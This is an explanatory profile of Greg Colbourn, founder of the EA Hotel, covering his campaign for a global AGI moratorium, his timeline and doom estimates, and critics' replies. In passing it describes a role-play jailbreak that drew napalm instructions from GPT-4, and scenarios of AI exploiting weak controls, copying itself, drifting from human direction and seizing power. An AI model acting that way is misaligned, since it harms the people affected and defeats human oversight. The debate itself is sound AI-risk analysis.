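# Greg Colbourn's Call for a Global Moratorium on AGI

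## Who is Greg Colbourn, and how did he come to campaign against AGI?

Greg Colbourn founded the EA Hotel, a residence in Blackpool, England, for people doing charitable research and study. Since spring 2023, he has campaigned against the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He holds that the world must halt work on the most capable AI systems because that work will probably produce AGI within years, and AGI will probably lead to everyone's death. On his forum profile, he sums this up as "Global moratorium on AGI, now".

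The forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, and then fund or do them. Its best-known cause was at first global poverty. Many members have since concluded that preventing human extinction deserves far more attention than it gets, and that AI is among the most likely causes of extinction this century. Colbourn came to the subject of AI risk through EA and has debated it mostly with people in the movement, though he has since broken with EA.

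AGI is AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can. Colbourn uses a narrower, practical test, which is whether the system can do AI research as well as a top engineer. A system that passes could help build its own successor, and the successor he fears is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He argues that superintelligence would be what kills people, and that AGI matters because it comes just before. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend.

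"Timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists. "p(doom)" is forum slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, by which Colbourn usually means human extinction. "p(doom|AGI)" is the same probability assuming somebody builds AGI. Someone who thinks AGI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, but only a 10% chance of arriving this century, has a p(doom) from AGI of 9% for the century. Colbourn's case for an emergency halt depends on both claims in the title of his October 2023 forum post, *Timelines Are Short, p(doom) Is High*.

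### The EA Hotel

Colbourn has written little in public about his life before the hotel. He did a PhD and, by his own account, procrastinated through most of it. He spent the time reading LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, along with early writing on effective altruism, and researching 3D printing, which afterwards became his business. Then came cryptocurrency. His investments did well in 2017, and the next year he sold some ether to buy a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool for £130,000. (Had he waited three weeks, he noted ruefully, he could have had double the money.)

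Blackpool was a popular resort until foreign holidays became cheap. In a fundraising post in early 2019, the EA Hotel's staff explained that many of the town's old hotels never got permission to become ordinary housing. They stood mostly empty, which made them some of the cheapest property in the developed world. People in effective altruism had talked for years about moving somewhere cheap together, but nobody had done it.

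For up to two years, residents got a free room, vegan meals, cleaning, laundry and a small stipend, which Colbourn first budgeted at £30 a week. In return, they pledged to work towards doing the most good they could and talked to the managers once a week about their progress. The managers required projects to have a minimum expected impact, which they lowered when rooms were free. This all cost about £6,000 per resident per year, or £10,000 a month for some 20 people. Colbourn paid for the first year himself.

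Colbourn was betting that committed and able effective altruists were losing years to menial jobs because they lacked the track record to win a grant, and that a few thousand pounds would free each of them. Sceptics replied that grantmakers perhaps had good reason to turn these people down, and that a free hotel would fill up with people they had rejected.

In 2019 a forum member who had booked a stay at the EA Hotel was puzzled that such a popular project attracted so little money, and offered $100 for the best argument against donating to it. The opening post of *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* compared two ways to spend a hypothetical £60,000: on one researcher who has passed an EA organisation's hiring process, or on ten hotel residents who have not. Let p be the chance that a given resident is as good as the hired researcher, and assume that the other residents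 add nothing but do no harm. The ten residents are then worth 10p researchers, so the hotel is the better use of the money if p is above 10%.

An angel investor in the thread still preferred the one vetted researcher. The investor expected the top 5% of early-stage charities to be worth more than ten times the average, and could easily imagine that the hotel selected mainly for people not good enough for a leading EA organisation. Another commenter pointed to Y Combinator, the American start-up funder, which spreads small sums over many founders. The investor answered that Y Combinator also rejects plenty of plausible founders. The calculation cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on p. A bar of 10% is low if hiring in effective altruism was as erratic as many rejected applicants believed, but high if the hiring process was good at finding the rare exceptional person.

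The assumption that the other nine do no harm was also criticized. A commenter had warned in 2018 that the first bad project in a field can do more damage than another good one makes up for, and gave the first political protest for AI regulation as an example. The forum member offering the prize replied that residents live among colleagues who can point out such dangers, and was less worried about a person of middling ability in that setting than about a very able person working alone.

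Institutional funders had more mundane complaints. By October 2019 the hotel was spending about £5,700 a month and had almost run out of money. In the discussion under CEEALAR's *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* (2019), Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications to the EA Grants programme, explained with Colbourn's permission why she was not excited to fund the hotel's general costs. She was concerned about its management, its choice of guests, the risks of communal living, its handling of a staffing issue, and its dealings with the press. Colbourn thought the criticism about the press a little unfair, because newspapers had written about the hotel whether or not it wanted coverage, and there had been no trouble in the year since. On communal living, he said that most universities house students similarly. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the grants, added that she did not think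 anything had gone badly wrong at the hotel, and that most projects do not get EA Grants.

Gregory Lewis, another commenter, asked why the hotel had planned its fundraiser for after its money would run out, and whether it should have been buying the derelict building next door. Colbourn replied that he had bought that building himself, for £47,000. He conceded that he had probably been over-optimistic about the hotel's funding prospects at the time. Within eleven days of the appeal, the hotel had received about £9,500 in donations and £4,000 in back payments from residents, enough to fund it through to February.

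It is now a charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), and has remained short of money. In late 2023 its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, declined to support it again. CEEALAR (2023) reported that it had less than four months of funding left. Colbourn offered to match donations up to £25,000, but the appeal missed its target.

According to CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023*, the charity hosted 60 grantees that year, and more than 95% of recent applicants worked on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. In a survey of former residents, 80% of respondents were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety. Guests and alumni supplied about 7.4% of the year's funding. These are the charity's own figures, and former residents who stayed close to the movement were probably more likely to answer the survey.

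It is harder to know what residents would have done otherwise. CEEALAR cites Hoagy Cunningham, who became a researcher at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and who, the charity believes, would probably have taken an ordinary corporate job. When asked on the forum for a success it had been instrumental in, CEEALAR named ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps. The organisers of its UK branch met in Blackpool, and one of them later co-founded the wider organisation, which then had a grant to run 18 camps in 18 months. A handful of good cases among hundreds of residents is a respectable return on a cheap building, though it is also roughly what the angel investor would have predicted.

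### From recruiting researchers to demanding a halt

Between November 2021 and November 2022 Colbourn worked on a second, much more expensive scheme for finding talent, which he published on 30 March 2023. *Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment* (Colbourn, 2023) proposes offering the most capable people on Earth around $5 million each to spend a year on alignment. His examples are the mathematician Terence Tao and the competitive programmer Gennady Korotkevich. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name its dream team, and a prestigious fellowship would make the offer respectable. Unlike a prize, the fellowship would pay people whether or not they solved anything.

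Colbourn thought this approach suited alignment better than climate change, because a lone genius might solve alignment and only the small group building the first AGI would have to adopt the solution. A new energy source would still need millions of people to roll it out. He answered the objection that great mathematicians do not care about money by citing his own experience. As a boy he wanted to be a scientist and thought money crass, until he read about what a person could do with it for others.

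The most serious objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment. He argued that celebrated geniuses come from fields where people find out quickly whether a result is right. Alignment lacks that feedback, so they might do poor work without knowing it, and their funders could not tell either. Colbourn granted that this might be true but wanted somebody to test it, and he offered a significant fraction of his own wealth towards doing so. He also admitted a significant risk that the fellows would end up advancing AI capabilities instead. He had kept the idea fairly quiet because he feared that people would dismiss an offer from "a lone crypto millionaire" as a crackpot's. He privately approached better-placed people and organisations, but none of them took up the idea.

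By the time Colbourn published the plan, he no longer considered it the first priority. He had last edited the main text on 4 November 2022, and was about to post it when FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and a proposal to spend lavishly would have looked bad. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT and, in March 2023, GPT-4. In a note at the top of the published version, Colbourn wrote that these had persuaded him it was "too late for a plan like this to be our best option", and that a global moratorium on AGI development was now the priority. He welcomed two very recent signs of support: an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. He still hoped someone would take up the fellowship. He therefore changed his mind at some point in the five months before 30 March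 2023, because he no longer expected there to be enough time for research that might take years to produce results.

Colbourn began campaigning soon afterwards. On 21 April he asked forum members with low estimates of the risk which scenarios they were counting on for a good outcome. On 2 May he published two posts making his case, *AGI Rising* and *P(doom|AGI) Is High*. On 26 July his hotel, CEEALAR, invited people to apply for free accommodation, food and a stipend while they worked towards a global moratorium. Their work could include organising petitions and protests or drafting rules to cap the size of training runs. One earlier grantee had already worked in this area. Five years earlier, a critic had used a protest for AI regulation as the example of a project that might backfire.

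UK law limits how far a charity can campaign. CEEALAR told applicants not to single out parties or politicians for criticism or be needlessly provocative, and pointed to charities that campaign on climate as the model. Preventing human extinction would legally count as the "saving of lives".

Colbourn had run CEEALAR part-time and unpaid from the start. Around early 2025, judging by his count of "nearly 7 years" since the founding in 2018, he announced that he would soon step down as executive director. He wanted to work more on slowing or stopping AGI and superintelligence, which he had for some time thought the most important, neglected and urgent cause. His successor, Attila Ujvari, is full-time and salaried. When Ujvari started, CEEALAR said that Colbourn would remain chair of the trustees. It also said that it had supported hundreds of grantees to date and had increased its capacity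 by 70% by expanding into the adjoining building.

### Pause House

On 13 October 2025 Colbourn announced a second residence, a 12-bedroom house next door to the first, devoted solely to pushing for a pause. *Pause House, Blackpool* (Colbourn, 2025) offers a free room and vegan food, plus £50 a week for those who need it, to people who commit at least 20 hours a week to that work, whether by campaigning or by raising public awareness. Anyone with an income pays roughly cost price, £20 a day.

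In its early days, the hotel asked residents for a general pledge and let them decide what doing good meant. CEEALAR has since become more selective and no longer houses everyone for free. It now takes people working on existential risk for an initial six weeks, extendable to a year, and charges them between nothing and £900 a month according to their means, with a stipend for some. Pause House offers free accommodation again, but sets both the cause residents work on and their hours. Colbourn makes the offer in his own name, so the limits on a charity's political activity presumably do not apply.

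The commitment is also fairly expensive. At Colbourn's cost price, a resident who takes the stipend costs about £190 a week, or nearly £10,000 a year, compared with £6,000 at the hotel in 2019, not adjusted for inflation. Twelve such residents would cost close to £120,000 a year. Neither Colbourn nor any resident appears to have published an account of what residents have done there since it opened.

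## Why does he expect AGI within years and extinction to follow?

Colbourn set out his case in two forum posts in May 2023 and a longer one that October. He argues that AGI is close, that it would quickly lead to superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. He can cite published estimates for the timing, but his case for extinction relies mostly on argument, and his critics have challenged that part most strongly.

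### The compute sum

In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) thinks the kind of model behind ChatGPT will very likely become AGI if companies simply train bigger versions on more data. If he is right, the date of AGI depends on how fast training runs grow.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters also count "effective" FLOP, the number an older algorithm would have needed. Colbourn used figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, which showed training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.5-fold, for a combined 10.5-fold a year. He put GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Three years of growth gives 10²⁵ × 10.5³, or about 10²⁸, in 2025, and six years gives about 10³¹ in 2028.

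Colbourn writes that a model somewhere between those two sizes is "probably AGI". He cites a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with biology. Her estimate is around 10²⁸ if training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, and around 10³¹ if human-level AI requires a large neural network that learns from short tasks. These are her least demanding hypotheses. Colbourn also cites an extrapolation of scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which 90% represents expert level. Models have since passed 90% without becoming AGI, so the extrapolation was weaker evidence than it seemed.

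At 10.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date of AGI by only about a year. Even if AGI needs a thousand times more compute than Colbourn's upper figure, it would arrive in 2031 instead of 2028. The growth rate matters more than the threshold. If algorithms stopped improving and compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, models would reach 10²⁸ around 2027 and 10³¹ around 2032.

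The early end of his range has passed. In January 2026 Colbourn gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving that year, so either effective compute grew more slowly than he projected or 10²⁸ is not enough. It is hard to tell which, because the algorithmic part of effective compute is an estimate. He had also cited a plan by Inflection, an AI start-up, to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute within 18 months, but it fell through when Microsoft hired away the start-up's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

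He also had to argue that nothing would interrupt the growth. Epoch had warned that high-quality text might soon run out, though it gave only a 20% chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. Colbourn pointed to YouTube, billions of phone cameras and a growing synthetic data industry as other sources of data. One commenter doubted that hours of phone calls and video would help a model much with writing code.

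John Halstead, another commenter, found the scaling argument plausible but noted that most researchers in language processing had rejected it in a survey. Colbourn replied that the survey dated from mid-2022, before GPT-4, and predicted that a new one would show significantly more agreement. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The two surveys did not ask the same people the same question, but the later result does not suggest the increase in agreement he predicted. But Chris Leong, who also commented on the October post, wanted to know what experts thought of scaling plus small improvements and clever prompting, which is closer to what companies do.

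### From AGI to superintelligence

Colbourn's "Ilya Threshold", named after Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is the point at which an AI system matches a top AI engineer. Past it, a company could run many copies of the system at high speed and have them design the next one.

In May 2023 he expected this to happen extremely fast, and warned that people might have only "a matter of months" to get AI under control. He described how GPT-4's successor, helped by planning software, plug-ins and reckless enthusiasts, could lead to a better model within weeks, the next within days and the one after that within hours. This did not happen. Over the next three years, companies released several more generations of models, and people still decided what to build.

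His October forecast that AGI was "0-5 years away" is a separate claim, and it has until October 2028 to come true. It is vague because he gave no probability. A commenter called Jason thought it could mean anything from 51% confidence to certainty.

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in effective altruism, also takes short timelines seriously but expects a slower transition. In *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, a comment on his blog, a reader quotes him as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The reader replies that office employment should then be collapsing by the end of that year, and offers to bet against it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% under four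 years, and 75% under ten.

A four-year gap would give governments and researchers time to react, which they would not have if each model built the next in days. Colbourn later allowed for a slower transition, writing in January 2026 that even if it took a couple of years, people would probably pass a point of no return not long after AGI.

### Four unsolved problems

Colbourn divides the task of surviving superintelligence into four problems. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a goal, or a training signal, that captures what people want. Inner alignment means ensuring the trained system has adopted that goal rather than another that scored equally well in training. The third problem is misuse, because even if researchers solve both kinds of alignment, somebody could order an obedient system to build a weapon. The fourth is coordination, because several AI systems that each serve their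 own owners could still wreck the world by competing or fighting.

In *P(doom|AGI) is high*, he argues that an approach that looks promising for one or two of these leaves the others unsolved. He also argues that every solution has to be watertight, because "all the doom flows through the tiniest crack of imperfect alignment" and a superintelligence would find any flaw.

He compares this standard with what companies had achieved. OpenAI had advertised a 29% improvement when it launched GPT-4. Users still got instructions for making napalm by asking the model to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story, and Colbourn thought this harmless only because the model could not make the napalm itself. By October 2023, a newer technique stopped about 90% of such tricks. At that rate, someone who tries ten different tricks has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In early 2026, he wrote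 that no alignment technique was even 99.9% reliable, while superintelligence would eventually require more than thirteen nines of reliability.

Colbourn gives no formula for getting from four problems to 90%. As an illustration, suppose that the problems are independent and that failing at any one kills everyone. If p is the chance of solving each problem, the chance of survival is p⁴. The table, whose figures are not Colbourn's, shows how the result changes with p and with the two assumptions.

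| Chance of solving each problem | Assumption | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | Independent, every failure fatal | 90% |
| 90% | Independent, every failure fatal | 34% |
| 97.4% | Independent, every failure fatal | 10% |
| 56% | People solve all four or none | 44% |
| 56% | Independent, half of failures survivable | 63% |

The assumptions matter about as much as the odds. Some correlation between solutions seems likely, since a cautious leading company, or AI that is good at safety research, would help with several problems at once. Colbourn's own estimate is also far more pessimistic than the table's 56%. He explains in a footnote that nearly all of the 10% he leaves for survival covers exotic possibilities, such as that people live in a simulation or that a superintelligence would discover an objective morality. He therefore gives researchers almost no chance of solving the four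 problems before AGI arrives.

A commenter on the May post objected to the claim that one failure is enough. The commenter wrote that Colbourn would have to show, for each of the four problems, that failing to solve it would probably be fatal even if the other three were solved, and that he had not done this for any of them. Colbourn replied that obviously none of the four was close to solved. That may well be true, but it doesn't address whether each failure would be fatal.

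In another exchange on that post, a commenter responded to Colbourn's appeal to Murphy's Law by pointing out that things that can go wrong often don't. The two agreed that a powerful misaligned system would exploit any weakness in its controls, but disagreed about whether such a system would exist. Colbourn thinks every AI system starts out misaligned, because people could live with only a tiny fraction of the goals it might have. Borrowing an analogy from Yudkowsky, he said that a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that does not make the odds 50%. The commenter replied that developers do not pick goals at random. They aim for goals people could live with, and they can miss repeatedly while their systems are still too weak to do much harm. Colbourn answered that they would have to succeed on the first try once a system was strong enough to matter, and that they were missing badly with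 weak ones.

### Could people survive a failure?

In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (April 2023), Colbourn asked people with low estimates to describe how things would turn out well. The replies mostly describe worlds in which alignment is imperfect and people survive anyway.

A commenter called titotal argued that an AI system with no wish to commit genocide would be much easier to build than one that shares all human values. Colbourn replied that anyone who could do even that had solved 99% of the problem. The commenter also argued that conquering the world is extremely hard, especially for a system whose enemies can inspect its "brain" the whole time it is plotting. Colbourn thought inspection was almost useless because researchers understood so little of what they saw. He added that an AI system would not need godlike powers, since a million fast copies of a human-level hacker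 could destroy civilisation.

Matthew Barnett described a future in ten steps. AI improves without sudden jumps, governments regulate it before it can take over, and training mostly produces friendly systems with slight flaws. Companies eventually hand nearly all jobs to AI, and people retire on generous welfare while AI runs the world. Barnett put the chance that AI suddenly seizes power and kills everyone below 10%. Colbourn thought this future was brittle, because slight flaws could still erase nearly everything of value over time. Barnett had described such a path himself, in which the values of well-behaved AI systems drift until they stop listening to people, with extinction as one possible outcome. He considered this path somewhat likely, though not more likely than not.

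The behaviour of AI systems since then has not settled the matter. In early 2026 a commenter told Colbourn that current models were surprisingly safe given how little care companies took, and expected AI to speed up practical safety research at least tenfold while adding less than 1% a year to the risk. Colbourn agreed that this was feasible, but only if companies paused at roughly the current level. Good behaviour from today's models is some evidence that developers can make AI behave as they intend. Colbourn gives it little weight because he has always said that these models are safe only while they are weaker than people. Others share his concern about superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covers a post by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and the continuing lack of a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

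### Other people's estimates

Most published estimates are far below Colbourn's 90%. Halstead quoted surveys in which AI researchers put the risk from rogue AI at about 5%. He also cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which professional forecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and experts on the subject gave 3%. Neither tournament figure assumes that anyone builds AGI, so neither is directly comparable with Colbourn's. Colbourn replied that the estimates predated GPT-4, questioned the forecasters' qualifications, and said he still could not see what justified the other 95%.

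Newer figures are higher, though not close to his. *AN OPEN LETTER*, an anonymous appeal, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers taken in 2023, months after GPT-4 came out. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, so the typical respondent's estimate was about 10% or lower. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20% and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. A few specialists go much higher. Hubinger told Colbourn in 2023 that his estimate was about 80%, but he disagreed that a halt was the answer.

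Colbourn suspects that people give low estimates of the risk out of ignorance, wishful thinking or a desire to sound respectable. In May 2023 he offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the risk given AGI is 10% or less, and he was still advertising the bounty in October. One commenter called this an isolated demand for rigour, saying that nobody had a detailed technical argument for a figure above 10% either.

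In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly complained that both sides relied on vague intuitions. He included the crack in the defences, as well as the optimists' hopes that AI will help with many tasks and that people will grow more scared over time. Colbourn thought somebody could formalise his argument. Ngo replied that nobody had come close, and that the obvious explanation was that nobody could.

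David Johnston's answer to Colbourn's April question did include a calculation. He gave a 99% chance that companies keep making a common-sense effort at control, 65% that no sudden change makes that effort inadequate, and 70% that human politics then copes. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance of a good outcome. He added a little for worlds where the problem is harder but people try harder, and told readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Some of his bad outcomes are unrelated to misalignment, but his result still suggests that someone can reject Colbourn's argument and be very worried.

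### How his own numbers fit together

Colbourn's 90% estimate assumes that somebody builds AGI, and his overall estimate is lower because he thinks the world might stop AGI development in time. Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) announces a wager on this forecast. In the discussion under it, Colbourn called the world "maybe 60% doomed". If he is counting only the danger from AGI, these figures imply a two-in-three chance that somebody builds it (60% divided by 90%). He also gave humanity about even odds of surviving the next five years. That implies at least a 56% chance of AGI by mid-2029, a little later than his October 2023 forecast.

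Colbourn also reposted the October argument as a thread on X. On 28 March 2025 he linked from the forum to an X post titled "How We Might All Die in A Year". That year has passed, but the word "might" makes the title a weak prediction. More recently he lamented on the forum that "the world will probably end" with so little money going towards an international ban.

### The 10% deadline

In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that because everyone's life is at stake, governments should treat the date by which AGI is 10% likely as their deadline for a treaty. He put that date at the end of 2026, and complains that people plan around the date by which AGI is 50% likely instead. He first posted the argument in 2022 and updated it on 5 January 2026. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year,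 people would be doing far more than they are doing about AI. If 2026 ends without AGI, that will not count against his forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

The 10% came from a website that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, where thousands of people predict or bet on future events. A commenter called fergusq found that one of the Metaculus questions counts an AI system as "weak AGI" if it passes a version of the Turing test, works out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, does well on a school mathematics exam, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. None of these abilities is dangerous or amounts to doing AI research.

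Colbourn conceded that he had left out a step and amended the post to say that AGI would automate AI development. He also argued that the question requires a single system, which would have to be general to manage such different tasks. fergusq replied that a company could train one existing model on precisely those tasks and meet the question's wording. Colbourn accepted the point, though he noted that nobody seemed to be doing this. He agreed that AI research at the level of top company staff would be a better test, but worried that by the time anyone could settle such a forecast, it would be too late to act.

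Planning for a 10% risk of extinction is reasonable whatever year it falls in, so this weakens the headline more than the principle. The forecasts he used do not show that AGI as he defines it had a 10% chance of arriving in 2026.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, rejected both numbers. He put the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom given AGI each below 10%, based on base rates, current systems and the progress so far. Colbourn asked what he would do if he believed the higher figures. Abramovitch said he might go fairly crazy, which Colbourn took as a sign that a wish to stay sane was shaping Abramovitch's reasoning. Abramovitch denied this and said he still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on. In *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, the thread that began with his comment, someone else put the chance of AGI before 2036 at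 much less than 1 in 10,000. Colbourn suggested that this person might also be avoiding distress. These suggestions don't answer either commenter, since one could speculate just as easily about why Colbourn believes what he does.

Abramovitch did not say which base rates he meant. Grilo had given one in 2024, while negotiating the bet. Mammal species usually last about a million years, so he started from a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction per year and cut it to one in ten million because he thought people had tight control over AI. Colbourn replied that there had been no significant technology for 99.99% of those million years. He thought a better precedent was *Homo sapiens* wiping out the other, less intelligent human species.

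## What exactly would be stopped, and do the objections defeat the proposal?

Colbourn has always called for a global, indefinite halt, but he has changed his mind about how much to halt and what would justify starting again.

In May 2023, Colbourn wanted to stop companies from training models larger than GPT-4, and thought the world might even have to go back to GPT-3-level systems. Governments would cap the computing power and data used in training until models were "100% aligned", meaning that no prompt could make them behave undesirably. He wanted the UN Security Council to back the cap. He also wanted an emergency lockdown of the AI industry, like the Covid lockdowns. He thought achieving this would take a public outcry by more than 100 million people.

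Nobody could have met that condition, by Colbourn's later account. In a footnote to his October 2023 post, he writes that progress in aligning neural networks is statistical and can only approach 100%. The same post replaced the technical test with a social one. Frontier development would stop until nearly all experts agreed it could continue without endangering humanity's survival, or until the world voted to resume anyway. He would accept such a vote even if experts still put the risk at 1% or 10%, since people might need AGI for some other problem or want to gamble on utopia. Developers would then scale up slowly, testing as they went. The treaty would specify from the start how to establish a consensus, ideally followed by a global referendum. The halt could begin in one country or for a fixed term, as long as the aim remained a global, indefinite halt.

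The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Colbourn would prefer both conditions but would accept either. His halt would therefore be easier to lift, but it would cover all frontier development rather than only superintelligence. In a later, undated comment, he also describes his goal as an international ban and taboo on superintelligence. By early 2026 he was talking about pausing at roughly the current level of AI, well above GPT-4.

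Colbourn is vague about how long the halt would last. He writes that researchers could work for at least five years before coming close to running out of useful safety research. He also suspects that nobody can make superintelligence safe, and suggests that perhaps people should never build AGI. Several objections are much stronger against a permanent halt than against a five-year one.

### Chips as uranium

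Colbourn would model enforcement on nuclear non-proliferation, with inspectors treating AI chips like uranium and large clusters of them like enriched uranium. In May 2023 he thought this was just as feasible as controlling nuclear material, because few companies make the chips or own big data centres. In October he added that computers already report a lot of data about themselves, so a rule against using them to train dangerous models would not be a big change. He expected a taboo to secure much of the remaining compliance. He argued that no country needs a police state to prevent human reproductive cloning, because people find cloning abhorrent.

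Robi Rahman, a commenter on the October post, called the comparison with cloning "totally wrong". He argued that people obey the cloning ban because hardly anyone would gain from cloning a person. He wrote that if companies stopped AI development for 40 years while hardware kept improving, anyone could get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop. Colbourn replied that nobody would get rich, because whoever built an AGI would lose control of it first.

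That reply works only on people who already agree with him. A government or start-up that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still expect to get rich, and those are the actors a halt has to restrain. Chris Leong, another commenter, doubted that campaigners could create a taboo within a few years. Colbourn answered that they had longer, because if AGI is close, regulators need only control the leading companies and their massive data centres, and the taboo becomes important later, when smaller computers can be used to build AGI.

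How much later depends on how fast training gets cheaper. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a contribution to the forum's September 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett (2023) writes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cites an estimate, from computer vision, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. The price of a $1 billion training run has to halve about ten times to reach $1 million. If both trends continue, that will take a little under six years. It would take seven and a half years if governments froze chip technology completely and algorithms kept improving, and about 25 years if they froze algorithms and let chips improve.

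On these figures, freezing hardware alone adds less than two years. The estimate for algorithmic progress is very uncertain, and that progress might slow if nobody could test ideas on large models. But Barnett thinks most of it comes from small experiments and freely shared papers, so stopping it would mean policing what is now ordinary free speech. Colbourn accepts that hardware research would need controls. Under his May post, he also hoped for a taboo strong enough to stop all algorithmic progress, since otherwise individual laptops and phones might one day be able to end the world. That is a much larger demand than inspecting data centres, and the comparison with uranium does not cover it, because an algorithm can be sent by email and is not a physical material that inspectors can weigh.

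The short-term task looks more manageable. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of high-end chips. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. Their findings support Colbourn's view that countries could enforce limits on large data centres without becoming police states, though not immediately. The findings offer little support for enforcement later, when a dangerous training run might need far fewer chips.

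### Scaling policies as the alternative

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of doom at about 80%, shares most of Colbourn's pessimism but told him that global stops and pauses seemed "basically unworkable". He preferred responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. He wanted companies to adopt these policies voluntarily first and governments to enforce them later.

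A commenter, Akash, pressed Hubinger on what would happen if one company's model showed signs of seeking power or copying itself while three to ten rivals were a few months behind. Hubinger said the government should force the leader to stop until it could show that it understood its model well enough to continue. If it couldn't, he said, the rivals would catch up and get stuck at the same point.

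At that point every company has stopped, so Hubinger's policy also includes a halt. Hubinger would wait for a test to detect danger and let each company resume once it satisfied a regulator, whereas Colbourn would stop everyone now until a worldwide decision let them resume. Hubinger's policy requires less of governments at first, but it also has to bind companies in every country with a serious AI industry. Otherwise, a foreign company that ignored the test would overtake those that obeyed it. The policy would therefore eventually face much of the difficulty that made Hubinger call a global stop unworkable.

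Colbourn did not answer Hubinger in the thread, but he had addressed scaling policies in the post. He called "responsible scaling" practically an oxymoron when AGI is so close. He argued that the danger was already apparent and that nobody could be trusted to notice when a model was nearly dangerous. He raised the same objection to conditional pauses, which other participants in the debate favoured. He also called the claim that safety research requires more capable models "all too conveniently aligned" with the big companies' interests.

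Some advocates of scaling policies do have such interests. *We're not ready* was written by someone who had spent months trying to get the policies adopted, and who declared a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. *We're not ready* also says that sufficiently advanced AI would present enormous risks, so a financial stake does not always make people play down the danger.

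Akash warned that some companies would never adopt a policy and that competition would make it hard for anyone to stop for more than a few months. The voluntary version has done about as badly as he predicted. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone could let less careful developers take the lead. Governments have adopted only part of the idea. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek fines from developers that break their plans, but the law gives the state no power to stop a training run. Colbourn was right that companies would not restrain themselves for long. Government enforcement, which is what Hubinger actually proposed, remains largely untried, as does Colbourn's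 proposal.

### Would a halt backfire?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) opposed both partial and global pauses. She argued that if only some countries paused, progress elsewhere would limit how long the pause could last. As the other countries caught up, political pressure would build to lift the pause quickly, and companies might then make a sudden and dangerous leap.

David Manheim, another participant, called this a "giant straw man", because he and others were proposing temporary national measures as a step towards international rules. Colbourn likewise complained that opponents kept assuming a short or local pause. Under his terms, nobody would lift the limits all at once, so there would be no sudden leap. Scott Alexander complains in *Open Thread 427* that most public debate about pausing still consists of people wrongly claiming that a pause has to be unilateral.

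But Belrose's answer to Manheim was reasonable. She did not believe that a national pause would lead to a global one, and calling the national pause a stop-gap does not bring the global one about. Colbourn describes the halt he wants, whereas Belrose was predicting what would happen if people campaigned for it.

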